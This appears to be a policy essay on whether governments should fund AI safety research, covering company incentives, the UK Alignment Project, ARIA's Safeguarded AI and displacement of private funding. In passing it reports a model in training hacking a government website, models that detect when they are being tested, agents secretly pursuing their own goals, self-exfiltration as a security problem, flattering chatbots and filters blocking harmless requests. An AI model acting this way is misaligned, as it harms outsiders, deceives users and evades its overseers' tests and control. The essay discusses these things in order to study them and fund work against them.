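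The sample is another weakness. The models date from 2024 or earlier and range from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, so almost any test that requires understanding the question will separate the largest from the smallest. The correlation might be much lower among the few leading models that people worry about most. Several of the models also belong to the same families, so the sample provides fewer than 26 independent pieces of evidence.

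A low or negative correlation means that somebody has to work on the problem separately. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments with automated researchers, for example, the agents reduced flattery by training small models specifically against it, without making them bigger. But the correlation doesn't show whether a company would pay for such work. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because users found it too flattering. Companies have good reason to remove flattery that annoys their customers, but may have less reason to remove flattery their customers enjoy.

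The case for outside funding is clearer for research on AI models' knowledge that could help people make weapons. Models gain more of this knowledge as they become more capable, so ordinary progress makes the problem worse, and the likely victims are not the company's customers.

### What the companies have done

If these arguments are right, companies will neglect rare dangers to outsiders. As evidence that they do, Trout cites press reports that leading firms rushed their dangerous-capability evaluations or ran them only after release. In one 2024 case, OpenAI employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

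Trout also mentions that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. It did so in May 2024, less than a year after announcing the team. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. OpenAI's decision supports Trout, because the team was working on a distant problem, but a competitor was willing to pay one of its leaders to continue. Anyone considering a grant to replace the lost research would have had to take that into account.

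Anthropic has also paid for safeguards that mainly benefit people other than its customers. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. An earlier version of such filters had increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24%. The filters also occasionally block customers' harmless requests.

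Companies sometimes pay to prevent non-product accidents. They may fear regulation or lawsuits, want to keep public promises, or employ people who care about the danger. They also share a reputation. Trout compares a major AI disaster to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the whole American nuclear industry, not just the plant's owner. But each AI company pays for its own precautions while its competitors share the benefit, so a shared reputation gives it only part of the incentive it should have.

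OpenAI itself had an accident outside its products in 2026, when a model in training hacked an Australian government website. Such an incident gives a company strong reasons to act, and a company that halts training to fix the problem gives up money partly to protect strangers. But halting training is not research, and because it happens after the harm, it provides little evidence about whether the company would have paid to find the problem beforehand.

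### What researchers say and publish

Trout's most general evidence that safety research is neglected is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 70% wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, up from 68% in the previous survey. When the examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI systems, about the same share wanted higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout concludes that the neglect mainly concerns catastrophic risks.

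That reading is plausible, but the survey doesn't show that companies underspend. Respondents said how much priority society should give to safety research, not who should pay for it. Someone who wanted companies to spend more would have given the same answer as someone who wanted more grants. The field has also grown a great deal since 2023.

AI companies do a lot of safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that the work is increasingly moving from universities to AI companies and well-funded non-profits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compared five AI companies with six leading American universities and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the universities.

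The same study found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with the dangers of AI in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and hallucinated content. It attributes this low share partly to commercial incentives, since a company may not want to publish findings that would put off customers or attract regulators.

But the figure for universities was only 6%, even though they don't sell chatbots. A shortage of data probably explains more than the profit motive does, because only the companies have records of how people use their products. If so, a grant would achieve little unless it came with access to those records. The study's count also relied on keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which would miss some relevant work.

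Counts of published papers are also least reliable for the research that companies have most reason to fund. Trout is most confident that companies are working on hallucination, yet it appears here among the neglected problems. Both could be true, because a company that discovers how to make a chatbot invent fewer facts can make money by keeping the discovery to itself.

### Problems that company leaders can see

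Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, divides safety problems differently in "Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems", a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a model until it is solved. An illegible problem is too obscure or too hard to explain, so they would release the model anyway.

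If leaders do wait for solutions to legible problems, they have a strong reason to fund them. Dai goes further and argues that outsiders who work on these problems may do harm. Solving such a problem removes an obstacle to release, so the model comes out sooner and researchers have less time to work on its illegible problems. He thinks making the illegible problems understandable would be more useful.

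Dai and Trout disagree about dangers that everyone understands but that mainly threaten people outside the company. Trout's argument implies that companies will neglect these dangers, while Dai's implies that companies will deal with them before release. Anthropic's weapons filters fit Dai's argument. Hurried safety tests fit Trout's better, since a company whose launch depended on the results would not have fixed the date in advance.

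The hurried tests also weaken Dai's stronger claim. If a company is going to release a model whether or not a known problem is solved, solving it makes the release safer without making it happen sooner. The claim is most convincing for a problem that is delaying a valuable product, such as unreliability that keeps banks from buying it.

A public funder would have trouble applying Dai's advice, because officials also have to understand a problem before they can pay for research on it. An applicant who explains a danger clearly enough to win a grant has already made it a little more legible, perhaps to the companies as well.

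### Four kinds of safety research

How exploratory a project is and whether a company could profit from it are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The table gives an example of each.

| | A company could capture much of the benefit | A company could capture little of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploratory** | Inventing a new training method that stops models from making things up, and keeping it secret | Finding a way to estimate the chance that a model will do something catastrophic once in a hundred million conversations |
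| **Refining** | Collecting more examples to teach a chatbot not to give bad legal advice | Keeping a shared set of dangerous-capability tests up to date |

The chatbot examples need no grant, because companies already do this work in Tsoy's model. A cure for hallucination that a company could keep secret is more uncertain, but it would be so valuable that several companies are probably looking for one. A government might still want to fund a university to look for a cure, so that everyone could use the result, but it couldn't argue that the research wouldn't happen otherwise.

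Research on estimating the risk of very rare catastrophes fits the usual argument for public grants well, because a company that succeeded at it might learn only that its own product was more dangerous than it had thought.

Updating shared tests involves no great discovery, but companies have little reason to pay for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why the work never ends. A test question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. Once every model can answer it, it no longer distinguishes between them, and someone has to write a harder one. Models outscored people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, only eighteen months after its release. As the questions get harder, fewer experts can write them, and those experts charge more.

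The producer of a benchmark captures only a share of its value to society, which Esposito and Zhang call α. A private producer therefore stops spending when α times the extra value equals the extra cost, but society would benefit from more spending until the full extra value equals the extra cost. Suppose that spending I million dollars on a benchmark produces benefits worth 20√I million dollars. The best amount to spend for society would be 100 million, which produces benefits of 200 million. A producer that captures a fifth of the benefits would spend only 4 million, producing benefits of 40 million.

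Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below 1 and don't measure it, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. Their evidence that expert question-writers are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and would benefit if people believed they were valuable. The basic argument doesn't depend on that evidence. Regulators, customers and rival companies can all use a trustworthy comparison of models, and most of them pay nothing for it.

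Large AI companies already pay for private tests of their own models. But outsiders have little reason to trust a test that the company designed and scored itself, and two companies' private tests can't show which model is more dangerous.

Unlike most research that governments fund, a benchmark also loses value if its owner publishes all of it. The questions end up in training data, and models can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and marking them. Someone independent would have to hold the questions and replace them for as long as companies kept building better models, which is much longer than a typical research grant lasts.

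## What safety research do governments fund now?

Britain has two large grant programmes for AI safety research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. ARIA runs Safeguarded AI, which develops ways to prove mathematically that a system is safe. Other governments also fund AI safety, but the money often goes to testing, standards or general AI research.

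### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. That was more than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, spent on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of the applications. The winners came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000.

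AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. The fund invites answers from many disciplines, including complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require), game theory, cryptography and cognitive science.

The checklist for telling primary research from refinement can be applied to a few of the projects:

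- Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford is trying to describe mathematically how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. This is exploratory, since nobody knows whether one model can cover the different ways in which training goes wrong.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what happens when a designer can make a system forget things, which employers can't do with people. This is exploratory too, because it brings in tools from a distant field.
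- Bei Jiang, a Canadian statistician, is looking for ways to estimate failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them, using methods from other fields that study rare events. This is exploratory work from which a company would struggle to profit.
- John Duchi of Stanford leads a project on what data an AI system needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. The closest existing method is RLHF, so the project is probably nearer to refinement, though a surprising theorem could change that.
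- Linglong Kong, another Canadian statistician, is testing whether a statistical method of retraining models while they are in use can correct bad behaviour that emerges later. This is also closer to refinement, because developers already retrain models to correct them.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the projects of Van Roy and Duchi, and the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) describes those of Jiang and Kong.

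Another project is harder to classify as primary research or refinement. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, has funding for five researchers to spend two years studying models that can detect when they are being tested. The researchers plan to produce benchmarks, datasets and methods for reducing this ability. Another benchmark would be refinement, but a reliable way to stop a model from distinguishing a test from real use would be a discovery.

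Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The solutions reached by the new optimiser should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer ones. The project is exploratory, but it will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Every AI company wants faster training, so the main argument for a grant is that the result would be published.

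These seven projects aren't a random sample, because AISI chose some of them to show the range of its portfolio and the others come from announcements by the winners' institutions. Still, the fund clearly supports a lot of exploratory research, and more of it is theoretical than one would expect from the published safety literature.

The terms suit exploratory research less well. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, and six to 24 months for the fund's projects in general. One applicant asked whether it made sense to budget for postdoctoral researchers, since recruiting them takes time. A team that needs to hire people and build something new can't do much in six months, though mathematicians who already have an idea can.

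In March, AISI still expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The page gives no reason for the change. In June, researchers from the AISI team that had run the fund announced *Sequent*, a new non-profit that aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. The timing may be a coincidence. Researchers who had planned to apply in the summer lost their chance, and the field's researchers can't easily plan long projects around a fund that may open only once.

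AISI also offers smaller grants. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, which pays up to £200,000 per project for work on questions such as how to protect AI systems from attack. Applicants must propose research that wouldn't otherwise happen. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, and only if researchers report progress against agreed milestones. These terms work well for building a test but are awkward for a project whose second step depends on the results of the first.

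### Why would OpenAI pay into a public fund?

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the project's total funding. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it. Anyone who argues that companies underinvest in research that helps everyone needs to explain these contributions.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives two reasons for supporting outside research. OpenAI's own researchers are best placed to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI also wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods turn out not to scale, because a field in which everybody had worked on those methods would then have no alternatives.

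Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, makes a similar argument. He left Google DeepMind believing that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls that belief a mistake. Company teams naturally choose work that uses their special access, and he thinks this, along with culture and some groupthink, keeps them within a fairly narrow set of strategies. He was about to start an independent research organisation when he wrote this, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but his account is consistent with OpenAI's.

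The contribution is also cheap for what OpenAI gets. It paid for about a fifth of the fund and can read everything the funded researchers publish. A joint fund can pay for research that no single company would. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 4 to each of five companies. None would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, each pays 2 for something worth 4 to it.

It doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride. In the example, a company that stays out while the other four pay 2.5 each gains 4 without paying. Google and Meta are not on AISI's list of backers, and both can use the published results. Google does contribute to the separate AI Safety Fund, which is connected with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The fund's grants tend to support work closer to immediate use. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists grants for a monitor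 to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals and an automated way to probe models for biological dangers.

Independence is a more serious worry, because OpenAI partly pays for the fund and AISI, the government body that runs it, tests OpenAI's models. There are some safeguards. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant, and OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects are selected and only lets AISI fund more of those that experts had already reviewed.

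That arrangement limits OpenAI's influence over the first round, but it would do less in later rounds, because a fund hoping for another $7.5 million has a reason to avoid embarrassing the donor. There is no sign that this incentive affected any decision. To rule out such influence, a government could pay for the most sensitive projects itself, such as independent attempts to show that a particular company's safeguards fail, and use company money for theory.

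### Safeguarded AI

ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. ARIA funds programmes only if they are unlikely to succeed without its help. Safeguarded AI originally aimed to develop "guaranteed safe" AI, using gatekeeper software that would block any action without a safety proof.

The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and computer scientists would create a common language for describing the world and stating what counts as safe. A second group would train AI systems to use that language, and a third would test the results in areas such as energy grids and supply chains.

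The theory is the most exploratory part of the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis for most modern databases. ARIA wants a similar foundation for describing systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. It lists "Philosophical Applied Category Theory" and "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" among its active projects, and a chatbot company seems unlikely to fund either.

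Much of the programme depends on certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose engineers want to prove that a controller will always bring a power grid back to normal after a disturbance. They can't simulate every disturbance, but they can look for a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that is zero when the grid is normal, positive otherwise, and certain to shrink towards zero.

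In a very simple system, the distance from normal, *x*, might halve every second. Then *x*² is a suitable quantity, because after one second it is

(x/2)² = x²/4

which is a quarter of what it was, however large the disturbance. Anyone can check this in one line. For a real grid with a neural network in control, nobody could write down such a function by hand, but an AI system might find one. A small program that people trust would then check it, so nobody would need to trust the AI system that found it. One of ARIA's projects, at the University of Birmingham, extends the idea to systems governed partly by chance, where the quantity only has to fall on average.

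In November 2025, ARIA was about to choose a team to train specialised AI systems, but it cancelled the competition and moved its £18 million to the mathematical tools. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, had concluded that ARIA would probably choose nobody. He explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive "by default".

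The programme then dropped the next round of trials in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who has since become director, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

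The first of these changes is an example of a funder asking what companies would do anyway. In early 2024, ARIA decided it needed to pay for specialised training. Less than two years later, AI companies' ordinary spending had made that seem unnecessary. ARIA kept paying for the mathematics, which the companies weren't doing. A government that had signed a four-year contract for the training would have found it much harder to stop.

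The new direction also makes the programme harder to classify. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, mathematically proven to work, that would protect the internet connections of power stations and water systems. This would limit the damage a human or AI hacker could do, but it wouldn't make the AI system itself behave any better. The basic idea is also well established, since DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed about a decade ago that formally verified software could be much more secure. It is still unclear how far AI can reduce the cost of verification. I would count the theory as primary research and much of the cybersecurity work as refinement, though some of the systems ARIA wants to verify are beyond anything people have managed before.

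Companies will probably benefit from the tools too. ARIA plans to release them as open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train better models. A proof checker is useful for this because a wrong answer is less likely to pass it than to pass a set of tests. The same public money could therefore improve both safety and capability.

### The United States

In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and its close partner, the foundation Good Ventures. It funded university research on proving or testing the safety of systems based on machine learning, including in unfamiliar conditions. The NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving general performance. The rule was sensible because scores on many safety benchmarks tend to rise with general capability, and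 other funders could copy it. The programme has since ended, and its small budget reflects how little money the field had at the time.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project opened. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, working with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI. The stated reason was that nobody fully understands how the most advanced models work, which makes them hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan didn't include a cost estimate for the programme.

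DARPA has funded related research. Its GARD programme developed defences against inputs designed to deceive AI systems, and AI Quantified aims to develop mathematical guarantees about what a system can do. Both include exploratory work, but the agency's purpose is to give the armed forces reliable technology. A method for proving when a drone will recognise a tank may also be useful in hospitals, but it may stay secret.

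The Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. For the 2024 financial year, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute that later became the centre. That money is mainly for testing and guidance, which are useful for safety, rather than for research grants.

University researchers depend more on the NSF's general budget than on any safety programme. The White House asked Congress to cut that budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026, but Congress approved about $8.75 billion. Had the requested cut passed, a new $20 million safety programme could have replaced only a small part of the loss, because the NSF also pays for the mathematics, computer science and doctoral training that safety research draws on.

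### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute. Part of it goes to a research programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The programme gives Jiang and Kong $165,000 each for a year, with the option of a second. These grants are small by the standards of the AI industry, but each can pay for a few graduate students or a postdoctoral researcher. According to Amii, the Alignment Project includes four Canadian projects.

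In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, which it needs to enforce the AI Act. The work covers dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission is buying evaluations and tools from contractors, so the work is mostly routine testing and refinement. It can still be worth public money, because a regulator can't rely entirely on AI companies' own tests.

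Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 for research on technologies that let people share data and use AI with confidence. In 2024 it made the centre its AI Safety Institute. The original funding also covered subjects other than AI safety, such as privacy.

### How much of this is new money for safety research?

| Programme | Sum | Period | Kind of work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
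| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | Over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Launched 2025; first grants February 2026 | Largely exploratory, with some refinement | Today's methods may fail on more capable systems |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Exploratory theory; applied cybersecurity | People can't check AI-written software as fast as AI produces it |
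| Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Opened March 2025 | Mixed | Unsolved problems in AI security |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million, with charitable partners | Started 2023 | Exploratory and applied | Learning systems need to be safe in unfamiliar conditions |
| AI Action Plan (US) | None stated | July 2025 | Interpretability, control, robustness | Reliable AI for defence and other critical uses |
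| AI Safety Institute (Canada) | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Research grants and the institute's own work | Understanding and reducing the risks of advanced AI |
| AI Act technical assistance (EU) | About €9 million | Tender in 2025 | Mostly evaluation | Enforcing the AI Act |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50 million | From 2022 | Trust technologies, later including AI safety | Confidence in sharing data and using AI |

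Adding up these sums would be misleading. The £27 million that the British government announced in February 2026 included the £15 million from July 2025, so only £12 million was new, and almost half of that came from OpenAI. The Canadian grants to Jiang and Kong belong to both Canada's programme and the Alignment Project, so a simple total would count them twice. Singapore's funding predates its safety institute.

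Britain promised AISI an extra £120 million in October 2026. AISI funds outside research, but it also tests models and advises ministers, so the whole sum can't be counted as research funding until AISI publishes a breakdown.

Safeguarded AI's funding averages about £17 million a year. If the Alignment Project's grants last two years on average, it adds about £13 million a year, not all of it from British taxpayers, for a total of roughly £30 million. Although that is a lot of money for a field with perhaps 1,000 full-time researchers, it is very little for a government that considers advanced AI a threat to national security.

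### Why pay for everybody's safety?

Published research that makes AI safer in one country also makes it safer in others. In September 2024 scientists from China, the United States, Britain and other countries signed a statement in Venice that called AI safety a global public good. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions took up the idea in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025).

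Governments, like companies, pay the full cost of the safety research they fund but receive only part of the benefit. Britain produces about 3% of the world's income. If the benefits of a safety programme are spread in proportion to income, a programme that costs Britain £20 million has to bring the world about £670 million, or 33 times its cost, before Britain breaks even. Jones and Summers estimated that American research returns on average five times its cost, so a British government that counted only the benefits to Britain would turn down most research whose benefits spread this widely.

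Safety research could pass the test if it prevents disasters. Suppose an AI disaster would cost the world £10 trillion, with Britain bearing about 3% of the loss. A £20 million programme would then pay for itself for Britain alone if it lowered the chance of the disaster by about one in 15,000. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the calculation shows only that the spending might be reasonable.

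Funding the research is easier to justify when countries share the cost. Britain, Canada and Australia together produce between 6% and 7% of the world's income, so if they fund it jointly, the research has to be worth only about 15 times its cost to the world for them to break even. The United States produces about a quarter, so it could break even alone at about four times the cost. On this reasoning, it has the strongest selfish reason to pay.

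A country that funds safety research can also gain benefits that others don't. AISI's research gives British officials access to people who understand the models, and Irving recalls being asked in his first days there to correct technical details in an international agreement, the Seoul Commitments. The government hopes for economic benefits too. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, as calling trust one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI. A finance ministry may be persuaded by these national benefits, even if the research itself helps everybody.

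The label "global public good" fits published knowledge fairly well but safety itself less well. Everyone can read a paper on preventing a model from deceiving its users, but if one developer ignores it, people everywhere may still be at risk, and paying for more research won't solve that. Some harms are also mostly local. A test that catches bad medical advice in Welsh is useful mainly in Wales, so Britain has its own reason to pay for it.

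Governments also do not have to share what they learn. An army would value a reliable way to control AI agents, and publishing a catalogue of methods for breaking a model's safeguards would be dangerous. The American Action Plan justifies interpretability research largely by national security, and a government that funds research for that reason may prefer to keep the best results secret.

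## Would public grants add research or displace it?

A government can waste money on safety research, even research it has good reason to want, if someone else would have paid for it. Additionality is the research that would not have happened without the grant. Suppose a university team wins a £1 million grant to study deception in language models, and a charity that would have put £400,000 into the same study now keeps its money. The grant then adds only £600,000 of research.

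The charity can still spend its £400,000 on something else, and that counts too. Let *d* be the share of a grant that displaces other money, *s* the value to society of each pound of the research, and *v* the value of whatever each displaced pound does instead. Raising taxes also does some harm, for example by discouraging work, and *t* is the harm per pound raised. The net gain from each pound granted is

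(1 − d)s + dv − 1 − t

Each pound of grant money produces new research worth (1 − d)s and frees other money that does dv of good elsewhere. It costs taxpayers the pound itself plus t, which the table sets at 0.3. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI safety.

| What the grant does | s | v | d | Net gain per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces some private money | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
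| Displaces a lot of private money | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The same, but the research is less valuable | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Displaces a charity, which funds equally good safety research instead | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Displaces a company, which spends the money on something of no use to society | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

A funder can tolerate a lot of displacement when the research is very valuable. If v is 1 and the research is worth three times its cost, the grant breaks even when 85% of it displaces other money. That figure falls to 40% if the research is worth only one and a half times its cost.

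The effect of a grant also depends on whose money it displaces. A charity that cares about AI safety will probably look for another safety project to fund. An AI company might spend the money on making its models more capable, and people disagree about whether that would be good for society.

Sometimes a grant attracts private money, which makes d negative. If each public pound leads a company to move 50p into the research from something with a v of 1, the gain in the first row rises from 0.9 to 2.7.

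### What happened in other fields

Economists have argued about displacement since the 1950s. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results, a third of which showed public money displacing private research on balance. This was true of 9 of the 19 studies of firms or parts of firms, but only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

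The studies of industries and countries probably overstate the benefit of public money. If a breakthrough in lasers leads both governments and companies to spend more on lasers, it will look as if the government spending caused the company spending. But a study of individual firms can miss the benefit when one firm learns from research that the government funded at another. David and colleagues declined to give a single answer because the programmes were so different.

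Most of the programmes also bought research from companies under contract, often for defence. Unlike a grant, a contract can encourage a company to do more research of its own because it suggests that the government will buy the finished product.

In a simple model that David and colleagues use, a company ranks its possible projects by expected profit and works down the list until the next project would earn less than the cost of raising the money for it. If the company runs out of money before that point, a grant lets it do the next project, and its research grows by the full amount of the grant. If it can raise as much as it likes at a steady cost, it has already funded every project worth doing, and a grant for any of those adds nothing. The largest AI companies are much closer to the second situation, while university groups and small non-profits are usually in the first.

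Public research done outside companies can lead companies to do more research themselves. In a study of the American drug industry described by David and colleagues, Toole found that 10% more publicly funded basic research led to about 5% more research by drug companies six to eight years later. The companies could build on what the universities and institutes had discovered.

More recent evidence also suggests that public money can attract private money. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10% increase in government-financed research led to a 5 to 6% increase in privately financed research, using data on industries in many rich countries and on French firms. To isolate the effect of public funding, they used changes in defence research, which depend more on military needs than on how promising an industry looks. They also found that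 private research rose in the same industry in other countries. The result is encouraging, but it may not apply to alignment theory, because a government that pays for military research is often the main customer for the results, and no government buys alignment theory in that way.

These studies mostly measure spending, which can rise without more research taking place. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research money pays salaries and that the number of scientists can't grow quickly. He found that American government spending significantly raised pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's column about his findings, notes that mining and civil engineers got no such rise.

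Suppose a field spends £200 million a year on salaries and a government adds £20 million. If nobody new can join the field that year, pay rises by 10% and the amount of research stays the same. If every 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more researchers, pay and the number of researchers both rise by about 5%, so roughly half of the grant money pays for additional research. Companies that received no grant also have to pay their scientists more, and some will employ fewer.

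Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50% too high. If that applied to the value of 3 in the first row of the table, the true value would be between 2 and 2.3, and the net gain would fall from 0.9 to between 0.3 and 0.5. That calculation gives no weight to the researchers' higher incomes, which benefit them but don't make anyone else safer.

### Who would have paid for the safety research?

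Goolsbee's problem seems to be worst in fields like AI safety, which is small and has many researchers whose skills AI companies also want. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers in their 2026 study $150 an hour. At that rate a year of full-time work costs about $300,000, so an average grant from Britain's Alignment Project would pay one person for two years and leave nothing for computing.

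Universities pay much less than that, so in practice the same money supports more researchers, though mainly those who are content with a university salary. If a grant does persuade someone to leave a company's safety team, the company loses the researcher the university gains, so the grant has displaced research even though it hasn't displaced any money.

A funder can avoid some of this displacement by recruiting researchers from outside the field. The Alignment Project pays economists, statisticians and complexity theorists, most of whom would not otherwise have joined an AI company. They do give up research in their own subjects. They may also need a year or two to learn which safety problems are worth working on, so this approach suits a long programme better than a six-month grant.

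Judging by the table, there is less reason to worry that public grants would displace money from large charities. If a government takes over a project that Open Philanthropy would have funded, the charity can fund its next choice instead. The loss to AI safety research becomes serious only if the charity is running out of good projects, or decides that governments have the field covered and moves to another cause.

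Some safety research depends on access to a company's most advanced models, which a grant can't buy. Researchers without that access can study small models that developers have published in full, as Chen and colleagues mostly did. That works for common faults such as flattery, but less well for faults that appear only in the most capable models.

Funding agencies also have to want to support research that would not happen otherwise, and their incentives can work against this. Officials look good when a project they backed succeeds, whether or not it needed the money. David and colleagues warn that pressure for high success rates pushes agencies towards projects that companies would find profitable. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten suggests rewarding officials for choosing socially useful projects, but not if a firm would have done the work without a subsidy. He admits that this would be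 difficult to put into practice, since nobody sees what the firm would have done.

The Alignment Project could roughly estimate how much of the research it funds would have happened anyway by following the applicants it turned down, including 41 teams that reached the shortlist. If 30 of those teams found other money and did the research, displacement would be at least about 70% among projects of that quality. The figure for the 60 winners could be higher, because stronger projects should find it easier to get money elsewhere. This would require little more than a questionnaire in two years' time.

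### What would another $10 million do?

*Expert Survey*, a 2025 study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, comes close to measuring what extra money would achieve. It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 replied. They scored each area they knew from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage, and on how far an extra $10 million would advance it in two years. The survey defines an area's "promise" as the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

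| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Progress from $10 million (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
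| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Practical evaluation ranked much higher than theory. Nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas involve measuring, detecting or monitoring dangers, while the mathematical theory of how networks learn ranked near the bottom. Taken at face value, this counts against Trout's case, because the experts saw the best returns in areas that include much refinement and routine testing.

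However, the ranking rests on few opinions, since only three to nine people rated each of the top five areas. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, its promise score would have dropped to 18.4, putting it sixth. People also chose which areas to rate, and the survey encouraged them to stick to their own expertise, so many were probably judging their own line of work. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and ready for funding.

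*Expert Survey* also reports that eight important areas would make little progress with $10 million over two years, though its table lists nine. Six of them are security problems, such as stopping a model from copying itself out of a company's computers. The others are exploratory, including how language models reason and how to find out what a model knows but does not report. The survey also lists the research on reasoning among the 15 most promising areas, even though it scored 3.5 for progress, below the survey's stated minimum of 4.

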